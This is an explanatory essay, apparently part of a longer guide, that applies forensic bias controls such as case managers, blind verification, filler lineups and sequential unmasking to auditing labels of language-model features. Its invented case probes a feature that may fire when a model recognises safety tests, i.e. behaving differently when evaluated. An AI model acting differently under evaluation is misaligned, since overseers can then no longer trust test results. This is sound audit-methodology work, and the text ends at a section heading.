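If a laboratory withholds context from its examiners, someone else still has to know it. *How Much Information is Too Much* (2019), from CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a report by William Thompson. One of his proposals is to divide a laboratory's work between *case managers*, who know the context, and examiners, who make the comparisons. The manager can then deal with the police and decide what each examiner should see. According to *Bias is persistent*, a study of the order in which experts receive information, the manager should give examiners the most diagnostic information first and withhold the rest, especially anything irrelevant to the task.

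Deciding what is relevant can be hard. CSAFE points out that details of where the evidence was found may help an examiner or create bias. A fingerprint examiner might need to know that a print came from a curved bottle, since curves distort prints, but doesn't need to know that the suspect confessed. Similarly, an audit examiner should know that the passages are extracts from longer conversations, because an extract may end abruptly. Whether the chat model refused the request is irrelevant to what the feature represents.

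The team in the invented case had planned to tell the examiner that the feature may affect refusals. The case manager removes this hint from the examiner's prompt because it doesn't help anyone match labels to passages. The second group of mock examiners had the hint and still didn't single out "test", so the lineup should remain fair without it. The manager still repeats the 100 runs with shuffled passages, because the prompt has changed.

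Some examiners object that context makes their decisions more accurate, a counterargument that *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls persistent. They have a point, because a confession does make it more likely that the suspect left the print. But the jury will also hear about the confession, so if it persuades an examiner to call a doubtful print a match, the jury counts it twice, once as a confession and once as part of the print evidence.

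The audit team could make the same mistake with its earlier finding that the feature is active far more often on test requests than on ordinary ones. An examiner who knew about that finding might choose "test" partly because of it, and the team would then treat the choice as independent support.

Thompson also built a probability model of how forensic decisions contribute to convictions. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, its main result is that irrelevant information can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads an examiner to require less evidence. Even small changes in that threshold had large effects. But the model can't show how much context influences real examiners.

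Experiments disagree on that question. Most of the studies described earlier found that context influenced experts. But Pena, in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*, had expert examiners and undergraduates compare fingerprints and footwear marks, and found no effect of blinding. Participants first received a request form with a full case summary, no summary, or a summary with the irrelevant details removed. A review of the field, *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, also warns that many of the studies have methodological flaws or are unlike real casework. The risk of counting evidence twice is a reason to withhold context even where its effect on examiners is uncertain.

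### Blind verification

In *blind verification*, a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first result. Suppose each examiner wrongly chooses the suspected explanation 5% of the time. If they work independently, both will make that mistake in 0.25% of cases, or one in 400. If the second examiner copies the first half the time, both will make it in about 2.6%, or one in 38. Agreement among several examiners can be very weak evidence. In the Mayfield case, three FBI examiners and a court-appointed expert all identified the wrong man.

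*Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects* (2009) reports an experiment on non-blind verification. The researchers divided fingerprint specialists into three groups and gave each a different amount of biasing information. One group of 16 saw a worksheet and were told it came from an internationally recognised expert. Untrained laypeople also took part.

The biasing information influenced both specialists and laypeople, but it affected the laypeople more. Specialists became reluctant to declare that two prints came from the same finger. The specialists who received biasing information made 4 errors, compared with 46 by the laypeople. Knowing someone else's opinion can therefore make a verifier too cautious as well as too ready to agree, and either effect means that the second opinion is no longer independent.

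If a team verifies only positive findings, a second examiner who knows this policy can infer from the request alone that the first examiner chose a label. To prevent this, the case manager should also send the second examiner some lineups in which the first examiner answered "none".

In an AI audit, the calculation above would be far too optimistic if the second examiner were another copy of the same language model. A person or a model from another developer is a better choice.

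### How fillers hide the suspect's sample

Even without seeing the case file, a forensic examiner who receives a single fingerprint for comparison can infer that police suspect its owner. The *filler-control method* removes this clue by including the suspect's print among others that are known not to match. The examiner doesn't know which is which.

Huang explains in *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques* why a lineup also limits the effect of context. News of a confession may make an examiner more willing to declare a match, but it doesn't reveal which print is the suspect's. Suppose the news leads 30 more examiners in 100 to declare a false match. In a one-to-one comparison, all 30 errors implicate the innocent suspect. In a fair lineup of six, about five do, and the other 25 implicate fillers and so are recognizable as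 errors.

Quigley-McBride and Wells presented a test of the method at a conference in 2017 (*Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*) and published an experiment on it in 2018. Novice participants compared fingerprints either one to one or in lineups. The lineups neutralised the effect of contextual information. They also reduced false matches to innocent suspects, because participants picked fillers instead, but did not make participants better at recognising that no print matched.

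*Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (2020) reported two follow-up experiments. The first repeated and extended the 2018 study. The second used fillers only for verification, so that laboratories wouldn't have to build a lineup for every initial comparison. In both experiments, fillers reduced the effect of suggestive information and protected innocent suspects from false matches.

Results from novices may not apply to experts. *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions* reports that 43 experienced examiners became more cautious when they used lineups. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence* (2025) describes other costs to accuracy and confidence, which a later section covers.

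Fillers that an expert can't dismiss at a glance are also hard to find. Huang wrote software to build fingerprint lineups from a public collection of just over 1,900 prints and asked an expert to try them. The expert had to examine each print carefully, but Huang still concluded that making the lineups hard enough would require a much larger collection. Huang suggests reserving lineups for work that is prone to bias and has serious consequences, such as verification.

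An audit team could screen thousands of features by showing an examiner one label for each, then build lineups only for the few labels it intends to rely on. In each lineup, a second examiner would see the suspected label among fillers, without knowing which label the first examiner had approved.

Fillers don't hide the suspected explanation as well in an audit as in a fingerprint laboratory. A fingerprint examiner who learns that a suspect confessed still can't tell what the suspect's print looks like, but an examiner who is told "this feature may affect refusals" can probably guess which label AI developers would suspect. The team therefore needs to withhold context as well as add fillers.

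### Blinding an AI judge

A language model is easier to blind than a colleague in one respect. If the team turns off any stored memory, the model normally starts each run with no memory of the team's discussions. But a single stray sentence can do real damage, as the false notes in Brown and colleagues' experiment did.

The prompt is the obvious place for the expected answer to leak, so someone who doesn't know the suspected label should write the prompt, or at least read it before the team uses it. Worked examples need particular care, because an example about a safety test would draw attention to the "test" label. If the judge can open files, it should work in a folder without the team's notes or file names such as "test detection". It should also have no web access if the feature's label is published online.

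The team should avoid using the same model to write a label and to judge it. Even without access to its earlier answer, the model may repeat it, because whatever produced that label the first time will probably do so again.

Unlike a human examiner, an AI judge can take the same test twice without remembering the first attempt, so the team can measure how easily a leak sways it. For example, the team could give the judge the shuffled passages, which fit none of the six labels, and add "The team suspects that this text looks like a scam" to half the prompts. If the judge picks "scam" in 3 of 100 runs without the sentence and 25 of 100 with it, the judge is highly suggestible, and the team should replace it or check the test materials more carefully for leaks. Because "scam" is a filler, the team can run this check without learning anything about the real result.

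Researchers have also blinded auditors who investigate whole models. In blind auditing games, which a later section describes, the auditors don't know what hidden behaviour the model's developers planted.

### Placebo explanations

In drug trials, blinding depends on a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient that looks like the real one. Researchers have used the same idea to test whether explanations of a model help people. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) recruited 796 people online, showed them explanations of pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and asked them which model in each pair would be more accurate.

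The researchers had trained one model on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, then tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was better. Each explanation was a bar chart of how much each property of a listing, such as the number of bedrooms, supposedly mattered. Some participants saw charts from SHAP, a popular method for estimating these contributions, and others saw charts from one of two simple statistical models. The rest saw placebo charts of random numbers. All the charts had the same design and each participant saw only one kind, so those with the placebo couldn't compare it with the other kinds.

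| Explanation | Correct with 19 numeric properties | Correct with eight extra properties |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers (placebo) | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People given SHAP explanations scored 69.5%, while people given random numbers as a placebo scored 60.2% on the same task. About half of SHAP's improvement over the 50% expected from guessing therefore had nothing to do with SHAP. Dinu and colleagues suspect that the placebo group chose the model with the smaller error shown on the screen, a shortcut that was right for six of the ten listings. It was right for five of ten in the other version, where the placebo group scored 49.5%. Ridge regression did worse than the placebo in the version with extra properties, which suggests that a real explanation can be worse than none.

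Kim, Meister and colleagues (*HIVE*, 2022) tested four methods of explaining image classifiers on nearly 1,000 people. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions with explanations and tried to pick the correct one. In one version of this task, they were right only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

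Kim and colleagues withheld the names of the predicted classes, so participants couldn't use a name such as "sparrow" to find the answer. They also used bird species that non-experts can't easily tell apart. The second task resembles a lineup, with four unnamed options, and they chose this format partly to reduce confirmation bias.

Newer studies use similar controls with language models as the examiners. In Denamganaï's shuffled-evidence floor, a kind of placebo, the examiner receives a real explanation of the wrong conversation. This is harder to dismiss than random numbers because it reads like any other explanation. Yoo gave an auditing model evidence from the wrong passage, and Chen gave a scoring model labels from the wrong features.

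### What blinding can't prevent

Even an analyst who can't see the results can sometimes steer them. *Treatment Effect Bias from Sample Snooping* (Fisher, 2020) proves this for studies that compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. The two groups will differ in age, income and other ways, so the analyst must choose which differences to adjust for. An analyst who sees the results can choose the adjustment that makes the treatment look best. *Outcome blinding* is meant to prevent this by hiding the results until the analyst has committed to a method.

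Fisher objects that analysts can often predict the results. Suppose more of the treated patients exercise, and the analyst knows that people who exercise recover faster. The analyst can make the treatment look effective by not adjusting for exercise, without seeing any results.

Fisher compares two analysts who both want the largest possible estimate. One sees the outcomes and the other can only predict them from the patients' characteristics and treatment. Under certain conditions,

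average blinded estimate / average unblinded estimate ≥ ρ

where ρ is the square root of the share of variation in the outcomes that this information explains. If it explains a quarter of the variation, ρ is 0.5. For a treatment that does nothing, the blinded analyst will then report a false effect at least half as large, on average, as the one who peeked.

This assumes that the blinded analyst predicts as well as the information allows. With less accurate predictions, the analyst keeps at least this share of the blinded bias:

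1 − 2 × √(variance of the prediction errors / variance of the perfect predictions)

If the errors have 1% of the variance of the perfect predictions, the share is at least 80%. If they have 25%, the formula gives no guarantee, although the analyst may still introduce some bias.

Someone preparing passages for an audit has a similar opportunity. The preparer may never see the examiner's answers but still know that readers tend to mistake neatly formatted text for a test. Choosing the neatest active passages would favour the answer "test". Fisher's analysts cheat on purpose, but an honest preparer could bias the selection unintentionally. Having a script draw passages at random, under a rule the team has already fixed, removes the choice.

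Fisher also argues that outcome blinding isn't always necessary, and describes a way to split the sample that prevents this bias without fixing the whole analysis in advance. An audit team could similarly explore one set of passages freely and use a second set for the lineup. But Fisher warns that splitting isn't enough if analysts can still adapt their method to the second part before seeing its outcomes. The team should therefore settle its labels, selection rule and prompt before anyone reads the second set.

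Examiners can also guess the hypothesis, as many of the first mock examiners did. Asking the real examiner afterwards which label the team suspected isn't a reliable check. An examiner who chose "test" because it fitted the passages will probably also name it as the label the team suspected. The mock examiners are a better check because they guess before seeing any evidence.

An examiner who knows too little to guess the expected answer may also know too little to do the work. Kim and colleagues were testing whether the explanations helped, so they could use people who knew little about birds. The audit team needs an examiner who can recognise a safety test, but that person is also more likely to suspect that the audit is about safety tests. The team could use both a specialist and an outsider. If only the specialist picks "test", the cause could be better knowledge or a stronger expectation.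 To find out which, the team can then give the specialist shuffled passages, where knowledge gives no reason to pick "test" but expectation still does.

### Who knows what in the invented case

The team appoints one colleague as case manager and uses a script to draw the passages. Another colleague, the preparer, checks them for damaged text and removes names that would identify the model. The first examiner is the language model from the shuffled-passage runs, and the second is a human reviewer from outside the team. The table shows what information each of them has before both examiners have answered.

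| Information | Proposer | Case manager | Preparer | First examiner | Second examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which label the team suspects | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The six labels, in random order | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Results of earlier tests | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| That the feature may affect refusals | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The new passages | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
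| Where the feature is active in them | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether each came from a safety test | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| The feature's number and the model's name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The first examiner's answer | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The case manager knows nearly everything and could leak the answer, so all contact with the examiners goes through fixed written instructions. The script sends the first answer straight to a locked file. The manager replies to any examiner's question in writing and sends the same reply to both examiners. The manager opens the file only after the second examiner has answered, and the team records who opened it and when.

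## Deciding the order in which evidence and candidates are shown

The team now has to decide what the examiners see first. Eyewitness researchers and forensic scientists have developed different procedures that are both called "sequential". In a *sequential lineup*, the witness sees the candidates one at a time. In *sequential unmasking*, the examiner studies the evidence before seeing any candidate or background information. An audit can use either one without the other.

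### Showing candidates one at a time

In an ordinary, or *simultaneous*, lineup, the witness sees everyone at once. In a *sequential* lineup, which Lindsay and Wells tested in 1985, the witness says yes or no to each face before seeing the next and can't return to a rejected face. In the original design, the witness also doesn't know how many faces remain.

The idea came from the theory of relative judgment, in which witnesses pick whoever looks most like the culprit. A witness who sees one face at a time can't compare the faces side by side, so the theory's supporters expected the witness to make an *absolute judgment* instead, comparing each face with memory and deciding whether the match is good enough.

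The first results strongly favoured sequential lineups. *Conducting an Eyewitness Lineup* (Gronlund, Mickes and colleagues, 2015) reports that false identifications of the innocent suspect fell from 43% to 17% in the 1985 experiment. Correct identifications fell from 58% to 50%, which was not statistically significant. Two more experiments by Lindsay's group and a 2001 review also favoured sequential lineups.

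The theory has since lost some support. Its best-known evidence is the experiment described earlier, in which researchers removed the culprit's photograph and most witnesses picked someone else instead of nobody. Clark and Gronlund later came close to reproducing those results with a computer model that makes only absolute judgments. Suppose two faces in a lineup both match the witness's memory well enough to be chosen. The witness picks the culprit because he is the better match, but if he is missing, the witness picks the other face because it is still good enough. Innocent people are at risk under either theory, but if witnesses already judge each face against a fixed standard, showing the faces separately won't help unless it also raises that standard.

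### Caution and accuracy

Witnesses can make fewer false identifications because they are better at recognising the culprit or because they pick anyone less often. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists have used since the 1950s to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two causes. *The new science of eyewitness memory* (Gronlund and Benjamin, 2018) explains that each face matches the witness's memory to some degree. Guilty suspects match better on average, but some innocent suspects match better than some guilty ones.

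*Discriminability* is how far apart the guilty and innocent suspects are on this scale. The *response criterion* is how strong a match the witness requires before choosing. Police can raise the criterion by telling witnesses that the culprit may be absent, or raise it further by stressing the harm of accusing an innocent person, but neither instruction improves memory.

The usual measure of discriminability is

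d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often witnesses pick the suspect when he is guilty, and the false-alarm rate is how often they pick him when he is innocent. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that the match scores of guilty and innocent suspects form two bell curves of equal width.

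Researchers long preferred the *diagnosticity ratio*, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The two measures can disagree, as in this comparison of two invented procedures:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | Diagnosticity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Procedure B | 0.45 | 0.11 | −0.13 − (−1.23) = 1.1 | 4.1 |

Procedure B has the better ratio, but its witnesses are only more cautious, not better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Among 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects, B would spare nine more innocent people but miss 15 more guilty ones.

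Gronlund and colleagues make the same point with an example in which two groups of students take the same multiple-choice exam and may leave questions blank. The first group loses one point for each wrong answer, and the second loses ten. The first group has a hit rate of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. The second group answers only when nearly certain, so its rates are 48% and 2%. Both groups have a d' of 2.0, which means they know the material equally well, but the diagnosticity ratio is about 6 for the first group and 24 for the second.

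A fairer way to compare two lineup procedures is to calculate their hit and false-alarm rates at every level of confidence, starting with only the most confident choices and then adding less confident ones. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The better procedure has a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate.

### The dispute over sequential lineups

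The 1985 figures give a d' of about 0.4 for simultaneous lineups and 1.0 for sequential ones. Caution alone doesn't explain this improvement in discriminability, but later studies mostly failed to replicate it.

Gronlund and colleagues describe a 2014 review by Clark and others of four lineup reforms, including sequential lineups. In the first experiment on each reform, d' averaged 0.81 higher with the reform than without it. Across all the studies, the average difference was −0.02. The original result for sequential lineups was more favourable than 87% of the results in the review.

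An influential 2011 analysis reported that sequential lineups reduced false identifications by 22% and correct identifications by only 8%. According to Gronlund and colleagues, the 22% figure mixed up picks of fillers with picks of innocent suspects, and correcting this reduced the benefit to 4%. The unpublished studies in the analysis were less favourable to sequential lineups than the published ones, a sign that journals had preferred positive results.

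Gronlund and colleagues conclude that sequential lineups make witnesses more cautious and slightly worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Wixted and Mickes have proposed that witnesses do worse because they can't compare the faces side by side. A witness who sees six bearded men together can tell that the beard won't help identify the culprit and concentrate on features that differ.

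Field experiments have not settled whether simultaneous or sequential lineups are better. In 2015, Wells, Steblay and Dysart reported randomly assigning 494 witnesses of real US crimes to one format or the other. About 25% picked the suspect, with no significant difference between the formats, but 11% picked a filler from a sequential lineup, compared with 18% from a simultaneous one. In a 2016 study of lineups in Houston, Wixted and others used witnesses' confidence to estimate accuracy and concluded that any difference probably favoured simultaneous lineups.

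Supporters of sequential lineups can cite the 2015 experiment, which found fewer known errors and no detectable loss of suspect identifications. Steblay and Wells also found that biased lineups had less influence on witnesses who saw the photographs one at a time. If convicting an innocent person is much worse than missing a guilty one, greater caution may also be worthwhile in itself.

Critics reply that police can get the same caution from a simultaneous lineup by disregarding hesitant choices, and would then keep more of the correct identifications. They can also argue that the field benefit was small, because the drop of seven percentage points was spread over all the fillers. With five fillers, that is about 1.4 points each, roughly the protection an innocent suspect could expect in a fair lineup. Since nobody knows which suspects in the field were guilty, neither side can prove its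 case from these results. The American Psychology-Law Society's nine recommendations of 2020 don't require either format.

The critics' argument is more convincing for an audit, because the team can adjust the examiner's caution directly by changing the level of confidence it requires. Language models also seem to need the comparison, since Denamganaï's judge model was unreliable when given single accounts. The team should therefore show all six labels at once.

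The dispute also affects the "none" option. In Malpass and Devine's experiment, warning witnesses that the culprit might be absent seemed to do little harm. But Gronlund and colleagues conclude from the later studies that the warning makes witnesses more cautious without making them better at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. An audit still needs the option, but the team shouldn't assume that adding it makes the examiner better at recognising a true label.

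### The position of a candidate in a list

Even when examiners can see every candidate, they see them in some order. Fingerprint databases list possible matches with the most similar print first. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) tested whether this ranking affects examiners.

Dror and Wertheim gave test material to 23 working fingerprint examiners as part of their normal casework, and the examiners didn't know they were in a study. Each examiner compared 160 crime-scene prints with lists of 10 or 20 candidates, making 55,200 comparisons in all. The researchers left the true match out of most lists and put it first, near the top, near the bottom or last in the others.

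Examiners missed the true match in 26% of cases when it was first or last on the list and slightly more often when it was in between, but these differences were not statistically significant. However, examiners spent longer on the match when it was first, and quicker comparisons led to more misses. Its position also mattered more in quick comparisons, where examiners were more likely to miss it lower down the list.

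The 49 false identifications were concentrated in the first two positions. But in 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which suggests a slip such as a double click. The other 12 were still mostly near the top.

A wrong print near the top of the list may attract more false identifications because it looks more like the crime-scene print. Dror and Wertheim reject this explanation because some examiners chose a wrong print near the top even when the true match was further down. This is weak evidence because an examiner who overlooks the true match may still choose the next most similar print. A second experiment is more helpful because some of its lists were in random order. False identifications were again more common near the top, though there were only 31. In a third experiment, the position of the true match had no overall effect on misses or comparison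 time.

The database also gives each candidate a similarity score. Dror and Wertheim found that scores affected examiners less than position did. However, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that people thought a face looked more like the culprit's when it came with a higher computer score, even though the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

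Dror and Wertheim think it is too early to recommend random order for fingerprint laboratories. Random order would be easy to introduce, but a good ranking may help examiners find the true match quickly. An audit team has less reason to keep a ranking. Suppose a tool lists 20 web pages that may have taught a chatbot the wrong date for a treaty, ordered by their estimated influence. A reader who knows the order may study the first page closely, skim the rest and choose the first. The team might then report that the reader and the tool agree, although the reader was partly following the tool. The team should shuffle the pages and hide the scores, then compare the reader's choice with the ranking.

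Language models can favour a position too, as Denamganaï's judge did. Shuffling doesn't remove this bias, but it stops the same label from benefiting every time.

### Recording the evidence before seeing the suspect's sample

Forensic scientists developed sequential unmasking to prevent an examiner from reading the suspect's features into unclear evidence, as happened in the Mayfield case. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed it for DNA samples, which are often incomplete or contain DNA from several people. The analyst works in this order:

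1. Record the genetic variants in the crime-scene sample, estimate how many people contributed to it, and judge how likely the test is to have missed a variant.
2. Write down which variants would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. Look at the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and update the written criteria.
4. Calculate how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population.
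5. Look at the suspect's profile and compare it with the written criteria.

An analyst who follows these steps can't treat a faint signal as real on the grounds that the suspect has that variant. The case manager described in the previous section holds back the suspect's profile until the fourth step is complete.

A later version, *linear sequential unmasking* (LSU), applies the idea to other kinds of comparison. The examiner also states how confident they are in the first reading, and the procedure limits how much they may revise it after seeing the reference sample. A fingerprint examiner would mark the details in the crime-scene print and rate each one before seeing the suspect's print. *Biased and Biasing* notes that the FBI laboratory emphasized a linear approach more, partly because of the official findings on circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

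These procedures need a reference sample, but many expert judgments don't involve one. In 2021 Dror and Kukucka proposed an expanded version, LSU-E, for any decision based on several pieces of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) summarises its rules. The expert examines the evidence itself first, then the other relevant information, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before reading the person's medical history. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns these criteria into a worksheet for laboratories.

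The criteria don't always favour the same order. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's testimony in an invented abuse case. The file contained a video of the child's police interview, a transcript of it and a statement from the suspect, and Otgaar and colleagues thought that LSU-E favoured viewing them in that order. Only 16 respondents chose it, while 19 preferred the transcript first, then the video and the statement. Those who favoured starting with the video called it the original and most accurate record. Some of the others worried that the child's visible emotion would bias them.

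### Does unmasking in stages reduce bias?

In a published reply to the original proposal, the biologist Jeffrey Wells agreed that a suspect's profile shouldn't influence the reading of a crime-scene sample. But he objected that nobody knew how often it did, so laboratories that adopted the procedure wouldn't know whether it had done any good.

Brent Ostrum, a forensic document examiner, checked the studies that Krane and colleagues cited as evidence of bias. Several had tested students, and the studies that tested qualified experts had conflicting results. Ostrum warned that laboratories could create new problems if they introduced a remedy before they understood the existing problem.

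Krane and colleagues replied that some of the "students" were more experienced than Ostrum thought. In a 1984 study of forged cheques, the 12 participants had all trained as document examiners and four were already qualified to testify in court. Six received background information that pointed to a suspect, and handwriting from that suspect alone. Four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques. The other six received no such information and compared the cheques with handwriting from three people. All six correctly ruled out all three.

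This suggests that examiners can be biased, but it doesn't test sequential unmasking. The groups differed in both the information they received and the number of people they considered, and neither group recorded a reading of the signatures before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

*Bias is persistent*, mentioned in the previous section, tested this more directly and found that putting case information in a better order did not protect assessments of criminals' risk from contextual bias. That is plausible, because *linear* procedures only delay the biasing information, and assessors can still use it in their final decision. Blinding keeps it from them altogether.

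Recording an early judgment might itself create bias. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict and later a final one, and the two tended to agree. Some agreement is natural because most of the evidence was the same, but people may also be reluctant to contradict what they have written. An examiner should therefore first record observations, such as "the active passages mention invented companies", and leave the conclusion until later.

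Krane and colleagues argue that laboratories should act without waiting for more evidence because the procedure takes almost no resources. That argument is sound for an audit, where a script can control what an examiner sees. Even if the procedure doesn't prevent bias, having the first reading on file lets a reviewer see exactly what changed after the examiner saw the candidates or the context, and ask why.

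### A free description before the list

In an AI audit, the passages correspond to the crime-scene sample and the labels to the suspect's sample. An examiner who first reads the label "this text looks like a test" may notice only the test-like parts of each passage. The audit should therefore begin with a *free description*, in which the examiner, before seeing any labels, writes down what the active passages share and the inactive ones lack.

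The description can reveal an explanation that a multiple-choice answer alone would miss because nobody put it on the list. If several examiners independently write "these are all neatly formatted", the team has a new rival explanation to check, even if they later choose "test" from the six labels.

When a language model writes the description, software has to enforce the order. If the passages and labels are in the same prompt, the model has access to the labels when it writes its description, even if the instructions tell it to describe the passages first. The script should send the passages alone, save the description, and then send the labels in a second message.

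The examiner's choice from the list remains the formal answer, because using the description instead would require someone to judge whether "requests written like exercises" means "test". If the two clearly disagree, the team should report the disagreement and leave both unchanged.

### Pass marks set in advance

Before seeing the results, a team should write down its predictions and the numbers that would confirm or refute them. If it decides what counts as success afterward, it can call almost any result a success. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) shows the value of writing predictions down first and how easily the practice can go wrong.

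McCann wanted a complete account of how a tiny language model works. The model reads a string of brackets and reports each bracket's type, its nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far. McCann set four numerical pass marks before the analysis and also applied them to four more models trained on the same task from different random starting points.

| What the account had to match | Pass mark | Original model | Four other models |
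|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output probabilities (average difference) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Three passed |
| The model's weights (largest average squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30; all failed |
| The effects of altering parts of the model (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69; all failed |
| The effects of removing parts of the model (correlation) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

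The account missed the first threshold set in advance by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported a near miss and traced most of the error to the model's estimates of nesting depth. Without that threshold, it would have been easy to describe a difference of 0.000174 as excellent agreement.

The original model passed the other three tests, but McCann points out that it could hardly have failed them. The account was built from the model's own weights, so comparing the two had to give a difference of zero. The method for predicting the effects of changes was also mathematically guaranteed to match the measurements, apart from small rounding errors. These tests became informative only when McCann applied them to the other models, which failed them.

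This happened partly because the plan changed. McCann originally intended to write the account by hand and to predict effects with a method that required fewer resources. That method predicted poorly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 across five models, so McCann replaced it. The paper discloses these changes, but it describes a different one, to a training setting, as the project's only departure from the original plan. The pass marks were not changed, even though they now applied to different measurements.

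A team should therefore decide the whole comparison in advance, including the method and the data, and check that a wrong explanation would fail it. McCann checked the first test by altering a copy of the model so that it confused neighbouring depths. The difference in output probabilities rose by a factor of 977, so the test could detect a serious error.

### The order of work in the invented case

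The script prepares 60 sets of new passages. Each set contains passages on which the feature is active and passages on which it is inactive, and both groups include safety tests and ordinary requests. The language model examines all 60 sets, starting each one with no memory of the others, and the human reviewer examines 12. The script rotates the labels so that each appears equally often in each of the six positions.

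| Stage | What the examiner sees | What the examiner records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passages, with the active words marked | A free description, a confidence from 0 to 100, and any passages that don't fit |
| 2 | The six labels and the "none" option | One choice, a confidence, and the passages that support it |
| 3 | The full conversations, including whether the chat model refused | Any change of mind and the reason for it |

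The full conversations might help an examiner understand an extract, but they also reveal the refusals, so the case manager releases them only after both examiners have finished every set. The second-stage choice counts as the result. The team reports later changes beside it, and nobody can overwrite an earlier entry.

Before the script draws the passages, the team writes down its criteria. The lineup will support "test" if the language model chooses it in at least 36 of the 60 sets, the reviewer chooses it in at least 8 of 12, and the language model chooses no single filler more than six times. If the language model chooses "test" in 12 sets or fewer, the team will drop the label. Any other result will count as unresolved.

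These numbers reflect a judgment about how good a label has to be. With shuffled passages, the language model chose "test" 4% of the time, which would be two or three times in 60. Seven times in 60 would already be hard to explain by chance, but a label that fits so rarely would be of little use.

The team also writes down what it expects from the direct comparison with the rival explanation "this text asks for dangerous information".

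| Requests | Share that activate the feature if "test" is right | Share if "dangerous information" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests from safety tests | At least 50% | At most 10% |
| Dangerous requests from ordinary users | At most 10% | At least 50% |

Each explanation can fail this comparison, and both will fail if the feature responds to something neither group contains. The lineup is less strict, because a feature that responds to neat formatting might still pass it.

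The reviewer's log for one set shows why the stages are worth keeping separate:

| Stage | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Requests set in an invented workplace, where someone has to make one big decision" | 60 |
| 2 | Chooses "test"; cites four passages | 70 |
| 3 | Would now choose "none", because three of those four conversations go on to ask for something dangerous | 55 |

The formal answer for this set remains "test". The reviewer's description doesn't mention tests, so the list may have suggested the idea, although an invented workplace is consistent with a test. The reviewer may have changed their mind because they noticed something useful about the passages or because they saw the refusals. The team can't tell which from the log, but it gives them a specific reason to look closely at the comparison with "dangerous information".

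If the team has to change the plan, it records the date, the reason and what it had already seen. It is reasonable to replace a set because its text is damaged if the preparer reports the damage before any examiner reads the set. If the team replaces the same set after the reviewer has chosen "none", readers of the audit should be able to see that in the log.

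## Scoring the answers and estimating error rates

After both examiners finish, the case manager opens the locked file. The language model chose "test" in 41 of its 60 sets, a filler in 9 and "none" in 10. The human reviewer chose "test" in 9 of 12 sets and "none" in the other 3. No filler was chosen more than 4 times, so the results meet all the criteria the team wrote down. How strongly these results support "test" depends on how often these examiners choose a false explanation, which the team has to estimate without knowing whether "test" is true.

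### What each answer means

| Examiner's answer | If the suspected explanation is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected explanation | Correct | False match |
| Filler | Error | Error |
| None | Miss | Correct |
| Inconclusive | No decision | No decision |

The team doesn't know which column applies, so the only answer it can be sure is wrong is a filler, which is an error in both columns. This holds only if the filler is false, so the team checked each filler on 200 ordinary requests.

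An examiner's choice of a filler is much weaker evidence about whether the suspected explanation is true. The explanation may be false, or it may be true and the examiner missed it.

Examiners answer "none" when they think no candidate fits, and "inconclusive" when the evidence isn't good enough to decide. The lineup for "test" didn't offer the second option, but fingerprint examiners use it routinely, and it makes error rates hard to compare. Suppose the suspected explanation is false in 100 lineups, and an examiner chooses it in 5, answers "none" in 50 and "inconclusive" in 45. The error rate is 5% of all answers, 9% if the team leaves out the inconclusive ones, and 50% if it counts them as failures. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* shows with real fingerprint decisions that such choices can greatly change how good examiners appear to be. An audit should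 therefore report the count for every type of answer, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they prefer.

### One print or four

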